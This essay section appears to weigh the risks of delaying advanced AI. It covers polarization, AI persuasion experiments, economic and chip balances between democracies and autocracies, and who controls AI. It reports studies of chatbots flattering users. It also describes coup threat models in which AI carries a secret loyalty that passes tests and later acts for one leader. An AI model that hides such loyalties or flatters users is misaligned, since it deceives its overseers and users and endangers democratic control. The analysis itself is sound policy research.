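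The groups would also have to change as they grew. The Amish can do without advanced schooling partly because other Americans provide their hospitals and defend the country. An Amish majority would have to train its own surgeons and engineers, and long education tends to bring smaller families and more contact with outsiders. A society needs other traits besides high fertility, and nobody knows whether insular groups have them.

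People can also correct a harmful norm without waiting for their society to collapse. Vaccines ended smallpox without the disease first having to wipe out the cultures that lacked them. Governments already know that birth rates are low, although their subsidies have mostly had small effects. Hanson has little faith in such correction. On Overcoming Bias, he doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much so far. He also criticises MacAskill's suggestion of international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, because a body strong enough to limit competition between cultures might lock in its own values.

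Hanson's theory gives little reason to fear a delay of thirty years or less. Pew, using United Nations data, projects that the world's population will grow by 29 per cent between 2020 and 2070, with fertility falling only from 2.3 to 2.0 children per woman. The Amish and the Haredim would still be tiny minorities of humanity in 2056. Norms can drift much faster than populations, as Wei Dai feared, but the theory does not predict which way they will drift.

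Hanson also judges norms by whether they help a society survive and spread, a standard liberals would not use. MacAskill objects that higher fertility does not make a society morally superior. Slavery and conquest helped many societies expand, while women's education, contraception and acceptance of homosexuality may all reduce births. By Hanson's standard, some of the liberal values that people fear losing during a delay may be harmful drift, and their decline could be a correction.

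## What existing AI does to opinion and politics during a delay

Differences in birth rates take decades to change a country's values, but AI that people already use could change opinion much sooner. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and a delay in advanced AI would not stop them. The voters and officials who eventually decide what to do with advanced AI would have used these systems throughout the delay. One common fear is that the systems will make people hate their political opponents and then tolerate leaders who break the rules to keep those opponents out of power.

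### Dislike of the other side

*Affective polarization* is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards others. MIDEM's *Political Polarization in Germany 2025* (2026) distinguishes it from ideological polarization, which is disagreement about policy and need not threaten social cohesion. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They then subtract the average rating of the other parties, weighted by party size, from the person's rating of their own party. Suppose a woman gives her own party 80. She gives 50 to a party with 30 per cent of the other parties' supporters, and 20 to a party with the remaining 70 per cent. Her score is 80 − (0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 20), or 51.

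Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* combined 149 surveys from twelve rich democracies over about four decades. The average American polarization score rose from 27.4 in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020, and the American trend, 5.6 points a decade, was the steepest of the twelve. Polarization also rose in Switzerland, France, Denmark, Canada and New Zealand, though of these only Denmark's rise was statistically significant. It fell in Japan, Australia, Britain, Norway, Sweden and Germany, fastest in Germany at 3.7 points a decade. Since 2000 the trend has been upward in every country except Britain and Germany. The surveys used different questions and scales, so small differences between countries mean little.

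*In-Party Love, Out-Party Hate, and Affective Polarization in Twelve Established Democracies*, which covers 143 elections since the 1960s, concludes that people in most Western democracies may be no more polarized than before, but that their feelings about parties now consist more of dislike for other parties and less of affection for their own.

The internet does not seem to explain why polarization rose faster in some countries than in others. Boxell and his co-authors found no faster rise where more people began to get their news online. Polarization rose faster where politicians themselves became more polarized, although twelve countries are too few to establish a cause. Eurofound's *Social cohesion and inclusive participation in a polarised Europe* (2025), which uses twenty years of European surveys, names economic instability as the main driver of political polarization. But it also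 describes social media as decisive in reducing support for Ukraine. These findings are a reason not to assume that chatbots will polarize everyone, although chatbots, unlike news sites, can answer a reader's objections.

### Hostility and democratic rules

In surveys, people who detest the other party also tend to be less committed to democratic norms. In *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023) ran five experiments with 12,341 people in total to test whether the hostility is the cause. They changed how participants felt about the other party, mainly through games in which people had to trust one of its supporters with money. The change was equivalent to reversing three decades of growth in American polarization. It affected general attitudes to other people, but they found no evidence that it affected many political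 outcomes, such as how participants judged their own representatives in Congress.

A larger experiment in 2022, with about 18,000 people in nine democracies, had different results. Some participants read that supporters of their favourite and least favourite parties had a lot in common, and then wrote down at least three similarities. This raised their warmth towards the disliked group by almost 4 points on average, and by about 10 in the United Kingdom. They also became less willing to discriminate against supporters of their least favourite party, and more supportive of universal suffrage and of that party's right to stand for election. According to the University of Bergen's *Is Political Polarization Dangerous?*, Berntzen, one of the researchers, concludes that too much polarization is dangerous.

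That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The participants answered every question in one sitting, so the experiment shows only the effect of slightly warmer feelings over a few minutes. Their views on politicians who break the rules, which matter most for backsliding, did not change. In Italy, several effects were the opposite of what was expected. The experiment found no effects in the United States, which agrees with Broockman and his co-authors. Berntzen suggests that American polarization may already be too high for such a light treatment to work. Whether or not that explanation is right, the experiments give little reason to think that a few more years of partisan hostility would by themselves turn American voters against democratic rules. They do not test whether hostility makes Congress less willing to restrain a president from the majority party.

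### How well AI persuades

Existing AI can change opinions better than the most skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked British participants to rate a policy position from 0 to 100. The participants then spent a median of 14 minutes exchanging text messages with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

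| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for a £1,000 prize. Among participants who initially opposed the position, AI persuaded 48 per cent to support it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various groups of human persuaders. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

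AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its average message had 294 words and arrived in less than a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limit cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims strongly predicted how far opinions moved, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner wrote was false.

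A delay in advanced AI would not postpone this kind of persuasion, because it needs only fluent text in large quantities. Its political effect would depend on who used it. Rich campaigns could use it to replace their canvassers, but so could small charities. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI companies could choose which positions their models argue for, and so gain influence even if everyone had equal access. This is worrying in a delay because public opinion is supposed to restrain those same companies.

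### From minutes to decades

The effects fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. In this group, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared by about four and a half months.

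However, people who talk to AI regularly might keep being persuaded. If the effect fades at a constant rate and the typical gap was ten months, about 17 per cent of it disappears each month. If someone has one conversation a month that moves an opinion by one point in the same direction, the total effect approaches a limit of about 5.7 points and gets 90 per cent of the way there within a year. On this model, a thirty-year delay changes that opinion barely more than a two-year one, and how often the conversations happen matters much more than how long the delay lasts. But if a small part of each change is permanent, which ten months of data cannot rule out, decades of conversations could add up to a far larger effect.

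The model also assumes that every conversation pushes the same way. Rival campaigns would push in opposite directions, and outside a paid experiment few people will sit through 14 minutes of argument about a policy. A stronger reason for concern is a system that people consult daily for other purposes and that consistently favors one side. Children who grew up with it might also form their first opinions from it, an effect that experiments on adults can't measure.

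### Flattery and dependence

AI can also affect politics by agreeing with people. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues tested eleven AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. In experiments with more than 1,600 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more certain that they were right and less willing to make peace. Yet they trusted the flattering model more, so a company that wants to keep its customers has little reason to make it less flattering. Steve Rathje and colleagues found that after short conversations about political topics with an agreeable chatbot, people held more extreme views and felt more certain of them. A chatbot that disagreed had the opposite effect, but people preferred the agreeable one.

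A few widely used AI systems that argued for the same positions would make people's opinions more alike, but systems that flattered each user would drive people further apart. The clearest evidence so far that AI makes people more alike is about writing style. In an experiment with 118 Indians and Americans, Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha found that an AI writing assistant made the Indians write more like Americans. It is unknown whether their opinions would also become more like Americans' opinions.

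Flattery from AI may do the most harm to powerful people. An ordinary user's friends will eventually contradict him, but a president's staff may not dare to, and an AI adviser that also agreed with him would remove one more chance to correct him. Advisers have always flattered rulers, though, and an honest AI with no career to protect could be an improvement.

Skills can also decay when people rely on AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish clinics performed without AI, before and after the clinics introduced it. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the clinics might explain part of the fall. Voters and officials who let AI summarise every dispute might similarly lose the habit of weighing arguments, but that extrapolates from a visual skill that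 doctors had practised for years.

### Better arguments and agreement

The same abilities can do good. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A chatbot then answered that evidence in three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Long lists of specific facts seem to have caused it, as in the later persuasion experiments. But the method does not by itself favour truth. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experimenters have also used AI to talk people into conspiracy theories.

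Also in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator on small groups of British people. It read each member's opinion on a divisive question, drafted a statement that the whole group might accept, and revised it after the members criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. Philip Kitcher's account of moral progress calls for conversations that include everyone affected, and an AI mediator could make these much easier to hold. But a group can agree on something unjust, and it may not include everyone its decision harms.

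The benefits are subject to the same doubt as the harms, because two months is a long follow-up in this field and a delay might last thirty years. The effects over that time would depend largely on which uses of AI became common, and companies and governments can influence that. A chatbot that gives honest counterarguments and one that flatters its users may differ only in their training and instructions.

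### Rulers who no longer need citizens

Existing AI could also weaken democracy without changing anyone's opinions. Ben Garfinkel notes that democracy was rare in the past, and argues that industrial conditions made it possible and that automation may end those conditions. Factory owners had less to fear from voters than landowners did, because a car factory is harder to divide up than an estate. Refusing reform was also riskier for them, since crowded cities and mass armies made ordinary people dangerous. If machines did all the work, people could no longer strike or refuse to fight, and automated policing might make revolt hopeless. Elites would also have more to lose from democracy, because most people would depend on welfare payments and have an obvious reason to demand a larger share of wealth that nobody had visibly earned.

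von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reaches a similar conclusion from a review of research on why democracies arose and lasted, but gives less weight to fear of revolt. Across countries, armed citizens and democracy do not go together. He puts more weight on what rulers needed. They needed soldiers, and most European laws on universal suffrage came around major wars. They needed taxes to pay for those wars, and later an educated workforce, and in return they gave people political rights.

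Once established, democracies lasted partly because they performed better. Von Knebel cites an estimate that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20 per cent. Democracies have also tended to win wars, and to use information that Soviet central planners could not process. He thinks AI could erode each of these advantages, especially the last, because a government that can analyse everyone's data centrally may no longer need free markets or a free press to know what is happening. He suggests the result might resemble the Gulf states, where rulers get their income from oil rather than their people's work and keep support by providing services.

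The argument has weak points. Von Knebel admits that modern democracy is too recent to provide much data, and the studies he cites disagree about whether democracies innovate more. Automated weapons might also spread to ordinary people and make them dangerous again, though this would do terrible harm. Most importantly, the theory is better at explaining why rulers first granted the vote than why they still do. Retired people don't work or fight in wars, yet no democracy has taken away their vote. Their votes protect them, and so does the loyalty of officials and soldiers to the law. That protection would be weaker if AI replaced those officials and soldiers.

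### Haste, delay or limits

At first sight this argument favours delay, since citizens keep their bargaining power only until advanced AI makes nearly all labour unnecessary.

Existing AI would go on automating work during a delay, which could make rulers less dependent on their citizens. Suppose that dependence fell by 5 per cent a year. After five years 77 per cent of it would remain, but after thirty years only 21 per cent. If it fell by 1 per cent a year, 74 per cent would remain even after thirty years. At the faster rate, a long delay could leave citizens almost powerless before anyone had settled how to govern advanced AI. Building advanced AI soon, while people can still bargain over it, would help only if they could secure lasting guarantees before it arrived, and haste would leave them less time to do so.

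Limits on existing AI address the danger more directly than speeding up or delaying AI development. A country could automate accounting and still require human soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an unlawful order. It could also restrict mass surveillance and require AI companies to disclose their models' political leanings. Such limits would make the country somewhat less secure if rivals automated their forces, and von Knebel expects autocracies to have fewer scruples about doing so. They also require a government to restrict its own power, which is least likely where democracy is in decline.

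### Persuasive before it is wise

In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Wei Dai warns that AI may be unusually bad at philosophy and long-term strategy. Developers have no quick way to check the answers, as with the moral reasoning that worries Moorhouse. AI could then become good at producing plausible moral arguments and convincing people of them before it was any good at finding sound ones. Dai thinks this could slow philosophy down in absolute terms, as people adopt bad ideas from AI or use it to defend their own.

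Another participant in the thread expects AI to speed up philosophy more than most science, because philosophy requires only thought, not experiments. He also thinks AI systems have been fairly good at it so far. But Dai argues elsewhere that every argument invites counterarguments, so the number of lines of argument grows exponentially. AI can extend them faster than anyone can read them, but somebody must still judge which are worth following. Busy people will be tempted to leave that judgement to AI too.

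The persuasion experiments support half of Dai's warning, since AI persuaded people whether or not its claims were true. People cannot look up whether a moral argument is sound the way they can check a factual claim. The experiments do not show that AI reasons badly about ethics.

*Wei Dai's Shortform* suggests that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the question of what good philosophical reasoning is and how it makes progress. Dai thinks this could take decades and supports a long pause partly for that reason. But if existing AI can already persuade people with bad arguments, then people, including those working on metaphilosophy, would be exposed to it throughout the pause. A long delay would therefore be safer with limits on how companies and governments use AI to persuade. Without such limits, the people who ended the delay might be worse judges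 of moral arguments than those who began it.

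## The future economic and technical weight of democracies and autocracies

The health of democracy will matter less for AI if an autocracy leads in building it when a delay ends. Countries pay for chips, power stations and researchers out of what they produce, so shares of world output are a rough guide to which countries could lead after a medium or long delay. For a short delay, a better guide is which countries already have the chips and the best models.

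### Shares of world output

Economists compare countries' output by converting it into dollars at market exchange rates or by using purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for differences in local prices. A haircut, for example, costs much less in Delhi than in New York. PPP makes poorer countries' economies look larger. Market exchange rates are a better guide to which countries can buy chips from abroad, and PPP is a better guide to which can pay local engineers, builders and soldiers.

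Democracies produced about 70 per cent of world output at market prices between 2021 and 2023, but 60 per cent at purchasing power parity (PPP), according to the data-graphics site Voronoi, which uses the Economist Intelligence Unit's categories. Democracies' share is lower under V-Dem's classification, by which autocracies produced 46 per cent of output at PPP in 2022, up from 24 per cent in 1992, as Human Progress' *Democracy's Recent Regress* reports. India, which then produced about 7 per cent of world output, probably accounts for most of the difference, because the Economist Intelligence Unit calls it a flawed democracy and V-Dem calls it an autocracy.

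The table shows how much Voronoi's totals depend on one country. It subtracts the 2025 share of either India or the United States, calculated from International Monetary Fund (IMF) data.

| Classification | Democracies' share at market prices | At PPP |
|---|---|---|
| India and the United States both count as democracies | 70% | 60% |
| India counts as an autocracy | 67% | 52% |
| The United States counts as an autocracy | 44% | 45% |

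V-Dem still classifies the United States as a democracy, but no longer as a liberal democracy. That change removed about a quarter of world output, measured at market prices, from the liberal democracies' share.

A weighted average avoids these jumps. Nord and colleagues weight each country's score on the Liberal Democracy Index by its output, and find that the world average has fallen by more than 36 per cent from its peak of 0.60 in 2000. INSEAD Knowledge's *Will the Shifting Economic Power Balance Topple Democracy?* reports a fall of 65 per cent on a different V-Dem measure. But zero on that measure is just the average score, so a percentage fall means little, much as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. The more useful finding is that the average still falls substantially without China and the United States, so those two countries don't account for the whole shift.

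### The forecast that autocracies would overtake

Mounk and Foa predicted in *The End of the Democratic Century* (2018) that within five years the countries Freedom House rates "Not Free" would have a larger share of world income than the Western liberal democracies. The "Not Free" share had risen from 12 per cent in 1990 to 33 per cent, about the same as in the early 1930s. The Western share had fallen below half for the first time in over a century, and the IMF expected it to fall to a third within a decade. Mounk and Foa counted North America, western Europe, Australasia and Japan as Western. India, Brazil and Indonesia were in neither group, so autocracies could overtake the West and still produce less than all democracies together.

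The forecast was nearly right when output is measured at purchasing power parity. *The World in Purchasing Power Parity* (Sanyal, Arora and Sharma, 2026) lists the IMF's figures for 35 large economies. The 14 Western democracies on the list had 33 per cent of world output in 2025, as the IMF had expected. China, Russia, Türkiye, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Iran and Venezuela, all rated "Not Free", had 28 per cent. Including smaller "Not Free" countries such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates would narrow the gap. At market prices the forecast was far off, since the United States alone produces about 26 per cent of world output and China about 17 per cent.

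Mounk and Foa cared about these shares because they think people admired democracy partly for its wealth. Soviet viewers of the soap opera *Dallas* compared its mansions with their own flats, and eastern European governments reformed to join the European Union. The Soviet bloc never produced more than 13 per cent of world income, so it had little to compete with. If they are right, richer autocracies would make democracy less attractive, but probably over decades, so the effect matters mainly if the delay is long. A democracy's wealth also helps democracy abroad only if its government uses it for that purpose. Freedom House observes that in 2025 the American administration refrained from condemning fraudulent elections.

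### The next five years and the next thirty

Sanyal and colleagues collected the following IMF figures on shares of world output at purchasing power parity. Europe here means Germany, France, Britain and Italy.

| | 1992 | 2010 | 2025 | 2030 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.0% | 12.7% | 19.6% | 20.4% |
| United States | 19.7% | 17.1% | 14.6% | 13.9% |
| India | 3.2% | 5.3% | 8.2% | 9.7% |
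| Europe's four largest | 17.1% | 12.1% | 9.1% | 8.2% |
| Japan | 8.2% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 3.0% |

China's share of world output rose by nearly six percentage points between 2010 and 2020 but by only about one in the next five years, and the IMF expects a still smaller gain by 2030. Between 2025 and 2030, it expects the 14 Western democracies to lose about two points and India to gain one and a half. Over a five-year delay, shares of output would therefore shift mainly from the Western democracies to India. Whether that weakens democracies as a group depends on whether India counts as one.

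Thirty-year forecasts depend mostly on how fast China's growth slows. Rajah and Leng (2022), in *Revising down the rise of China*, projected that it would fall to about 3 per cent a year by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2040, even if China's policies remained broadly successful. They expected this slowdown because China's population is ageing, it has already built much of what is worth building, and its productivity is growing more slowly.

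An ageing population can slow economic growth by shrinking the workforce. Economists treat output growth as the sum of productivity growth, capital growth multiplied by capital's share of income, and labour growth multiplied by labour's share. If labour earns 60 per cent of income and the workforce shrinks by 1 per cent a year, the shrinkage lowers annual growth by 0.6 percentage points. The United Nations expects China's population to fall from about 1.4 billion to under 1.3 billion by 2050, with roughly three in ten people over 65. Later retirement and automation could offset some of the lost growth, and China already installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots.

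The IMF has also become less optimistic about China's growth, though not steadily. In April 2022 it expected China to grow by 4.9 per cent in 2026. By April 2024 it had cut that forecast to 3.8 per cent, according to the Danube Institute, a Hungarian think tank. By October 2025 it had raised it to 4.2 per cent, according to Statistics Times' *Projected World GDP Ranking* (2026). Pessimists have been wrong too. In 2014 the economists Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers warned that fast-growing countries usually fall back towards the world's average growth rate. East Asia Forum's *Asiaphoria or Asiaphobia* (2014) replied that China's growth would not settle at 2 or 3 per cent any time soon, and by 2026 it still had not done so.

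Forecasts that China's economy would overtake America's have done well at purchasing power parity, where it happened in about 2014, and badly at market prices. The Centre for Economics and Business Research, a British consultancy, predicted in 2020 that China would overtake in 2028, and two years later changed the date to 2036. Even Rajah and Leng, who were sceptics, overestimated China's economy. Chart data that the Lowy Institute published with their study put it at 88 per cent of America's in 2026, ahead by 2030, and about 15 per cent larger at mid-century. IMF figures in Kovalenko's *World's largest economies in 2026* imply 65 per cent for 2026. Prices and the exchange rate explain the shortfall more than China's real growth does, because American prices rose quickly while Chinese prices barely moved, and the yuan lost value against the dollar.

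With an economy 65 per cent the size of America's in dollar terms, China would need to grow about 1.4 percentage points a year faster than the United States to catch up in thirty years. That is possible, but Rajah and Leng project Chinese growth of 2 per cent by 2040, so in the later years China would grow little or no faster than America does now. Brookings' *Peak China* reports that by 2023 some writers thought China would never overtake the United States, or might even stop growing. The forecasts have changed so much in only four years that none of them is a good basis for deciding on a thirty-year delay.

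India could matter more after a long delay. Outlook Business' *India to Surpass China in Share of Global GDP by 2060* describes one projection in which India's economy becomes larger than China's. But India's output at market prices is now only about a fifth of China's, so India is unlikely to lead in AI after a short or medium delay.

### Chips, research and models

The United States is much further ahead in AI than its share of world output suggests. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues compiled data on about 500 AI supercomputers and estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of their combined computing power and China about 15 per cent. Their data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total and may leave out secretive owners.

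This lead in installed chips would help for little more than a year or two. The computing power of the leading machines had been doubling every nine months. At that rate, today's leading machines would have about 1 per cent of the computing power of those leading in five years. Growth could slow, but a country that wants to lead after a medium delay will still need to keep obtaining new chips.

Democracies control most of the supply of advanced chips. By most estimates, TSMC in Taiwan makes about nine in ten of the most advanced ones. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them, and the Dutch government has not allowed it to sell any to China. Chinese factories make AI chips with older machines, which is slower and produces more defective chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine,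 that the government wanted working chips from it by 2028, and that people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. A delay would therefore favour the democracies for a few years, and China after that if the machine works. The democracies' control of the supply cannot be relied on to last thirty years. Taiwan's position is also insecure, because China claims the island and could blockade or invade it.

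American export controls, which began in October 2022, limit which AI chips companies may sell to China. They make the biggest difference at first, while China has no good substitute, but they also guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers. The controls can also change quickly. In April 2025 the American government stopped Nvidia from selling China a weaker chip designed for that market, but reversed the decision within months. In December it agreed to allow sales of the much stronger H200.

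According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, China produced 23 per cent of the world's AI publications in 2023, more than any other country, although American institutions contributed more of the hundred most-cited papers. China's large number of engineering graduates should help it over the next five to ten years, but births there roughly halved between 2016 and 2024, so it will have far fewer new graduates by the 2040s. The United States can recruit researchers from abroad, including from China, but only while its government lets them in. China has a clearer advantage in electricity, since it generates more than twice as much as the United States and has been adding capacity much faster.

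The gap between the best American and Chinese models reflects all these inputs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had been seven months behind the best American ones on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Amodei's estimate of the American lead is similar. Some benchmarks show a smaller gap. On one site where users compare chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote them, the best American model's advantage shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent between January 2024 and February 2025. Users judging short chats may not notice differences that matter in long technical work, so the estimate in months is probably the better guide.

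### A delay for everyone or only for some

The seven-month gap matters most if a delay applies only to American companies. Suppose a leader is L months ahead and stops for D months, while its rival continues at a fraction c of its former pace. The lead is then L − cD months. If the leader starts seven months ahead and stops for a year, it ends up five months behind a rival that continues at full pace, but one month ahead of a rival that slows to half pace.

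China might well slow down if American developers stopped, because its developers learn from American publications and train their own models on the outputs of American ones. Without those sources, they would have to make more of the advances themselves, which is harder than following. But whether or not China slowed down, a delay of even two years would give up the American lead, probably to China rather than another democracy. In 2024, the United States produced 40 notable models, China 15 and Europe three, according to Stanford's index.

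If everyone stopped training more capable models, the American lead in models would stay the same, but other advantages could still shift. Chipmakers could keep improving their factories, and governments could keep building power stations. Little would change in a year, but after ten years China might make its own advanced chips, and the contest could resume on much more equal terms. An agreement that also limited chip production would preserve the present balance for longer, which gives China a reason to refuse it. If one country secretly broke the agreement, the delay would in effect bind only its rivals.

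Export controls are a form of delay that applies only to some countries. If they slow China by six months, American developers could spend up to six extra months on safety without losing their lead, or they could use the time to move further ahead.

### From national power to values

A country's current regime is a good guide to its regime next year, but a weaker guide to its regime in thirty years. Of the 87 countries that Freedom House rated "Free" in 2005, 76 stayed "Free" for the next twenty years. At that rate, about 18 per cent of today's "Free" countries would lose that status at some point during a thirty-year delay. Autocracies can change too, as South Korea and Taiwan did. Both were dictatorships in 1980 and are now democracies that make chips the whole AI industry depends on. If China democratised, that would raise democracies' share of world power more than any plausible change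 in growth rates.

The chance that a democracy leads when advanced AI arrives depends on which country leads and whether that country is a sound democracy at the time. Suppose only the United States and China could lead, and the United States has an 80 per cent chance of leading. Suppose also that the United States, if it leads, has an 80 per cent chance of being a sound democracy, while China has a 10 per cent chance. The chance that a democracy leads is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 66 per cent. If the chance of American leadership falls to 60 per cent, the total falls to 52 per cent. If American leadership stays at 80 per cent but the chance that American democracy is sound falls to 60 per cent, the total is 50 per cent. These inputs are illustrative, but for any similar numbers, a decline in American democracy reduces the total about as much as an equal decline in the American lead.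 A government that weakened its own courts and press to win the race could easily lower the overall chance that a democracy leads.

A country's power is an even weaker sign of whether it holds cosmopolitan values. The United States kept its lead in AI in 2025 while it dismantled its foreign aid agency and began to withdraw from international organisations.

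## Who would control AI now and who would after a delay

A democracy could lead in AI and still leave a few executives or generals to decide what its AI does. AI built soon would reflect the values of those who control it, who at present are the heads of a few companies. People who argue for hurrying assume it would reflect today's liberal values instead. After a delay, the controllers might be officials, army officers, or a body that answers to a wider public.

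### Liberal instructions, private owners

Some companies already train AI to protect liberal institutions. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks its models to refuse to help anyone gain power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. If advanced AI arrived soon and still followed such instructions, it might defend elections and courts more reliably than many politicians do.

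But whoever controls the training can change the instructions. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. If one unapproved edit could change a chatbot's behaviour this much, an owner who controls the whole company could change it much more.

Boards and staff can sometimes restrain company leaders. OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The threat worked because OpenAI could not replace them. Advanced AI could do their work, so staff would have less leverage over leaders as AI became more powerful and control of it mattered more.

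According to an argument published in August 2026, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would end liberal democracy by default. Terrorism, coups and dictatorship are already possible, but power is spread widely enough to limit them, since the most powerful person in the world has no overwhelming advantage over the tenth most powerful. Superintelligence could give its controllers such an advantage, and everyone else would then have civil liberties only because the controllers allowed it. A gradual release, in which no developer got far enough ahead to defeat the rest, might keep power balanced. The author gives this a 1 to 10 per cent chance of working, and thinks it would need a binding international agreement anyway.

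The conclusion is too strong if several developers stay close in capability, because none of them could then safely ignore the law. But the argument shows a gap in the case for hurrying. People are free today partly because nobody can overpower everyone else, and an AI system does not inherit that balance of power from the society that builds it.

### Coups with few helpers

A would-be dictator today needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse to help. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways advanced AI could remove this obstacle, even in an established democracy.

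- A head of government or military commander could replace people with AI systems that obey only him.
- The leader of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty. Military robots might pass every test, enter service, and later act together on his behalf. Later systems could inherit the loyalty if compromised systems helped to build them.
- A small group could keep the best systems to itself and use them for planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons until it was strong enough to take over.

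Company leaders are best placed to make an AI secretly loyal to them, since they control its training, while heads of government are best placed to demand its obedience openly. Either could get exclusive access to the best systems. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to test for secret loyalties and to share their best systems with several institutions. They want governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier, and they want AI to refuse unlawful orders from anybody.

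Nobody has yet staged such a coup, and established democracies have hardly ever suffered an ordinary one. That record is less reassuring than it seems, because until now coups have needed many willing people. The threat also depends very little on whether the public is liberal, since a small group could take over a tolerant country in 2030 or an intolerant one in 2060. It depends more on whether safeguards are in place by then.

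### How time could bring in the state

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast that the American government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought it absurd to expect officials to leave superintelligence to a start-up once they understood its military importance. In his view, the companies might remain formally private and work with the Pentagon much as aircraft makers do, but the government would be in charge.

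Aschenbrenner expected the state to step in because AI would advance quickly, so his forecast does not show that a delay would lead to state involvement. A delay would, however, give officials time to act before advanced AI arrives. They could learn what existing AI can do for spies and armies, then require AI companies to guard their buildings and vet their staff to keep the technology from foreign governments. If all of a company's researchers needed security clearances, the company would depend heavily on the people who grant them.

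Debt could also give governments more control over AI after a delay. Horowitz, in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, cites International Monetary Fund figures on 14 deals since 2023 that involved about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt and depended on $1.4 trillion of promised revenue. If a delay postponed that revenue, some borrowers might fail, and a government that rescued them could demand shares and a say in how they are run.

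A compulsory pause would also need officials to license large training runs and inspect data centres. An official with that power could favour a friendly company or threaten a hostile one. Bostrom warns that governments might exempt national security work, which would shift AI development from companies to the military. He expects this to bring more destructive uses, less democratic oversight, a higher risk of coups and perhaps less competent work on alignment. For a liberal, a pause with this exemption would be the worst kind, because it would restrict everyone except the military.

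However, a leading company that slows down and uses up its lead gives the state no new powers. Bostrom considers this kind of pause relatively attractive for that reason, although he thinks the leader is now at most a few months ahead.

If the state did take over, it might merge the leading companies into a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively argues against this. A merger would stop Western companies racing one another, but it might make China race harder. Its effect on security is unclear, because one project would be easier to guard but also a more tempting target. Most clearly, a merger would give fewer people more power, with no Western rival to restrain them.

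More projects also mean more people who might try to seize power, so whether having more projects is safer depends on how well rivals restrain each other. Suppose each project has a 2 per cent chance of attempting a takeover. If there is only one project and its attempt would succeed 80 per cent of the time, the risk is 1.6 per cent. With five projects, an attempt is more likely, but if rivals defeat nine attempts in ten, the total risk is about 1 per cent. Five projects are more dangerous than one if each attempt has more than about a 16 per cent chance of success. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

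### The Pentagon against Anthropic

In 2026 the American government tried to overrule an AI company's values. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply chain risk, which lets the government stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products.

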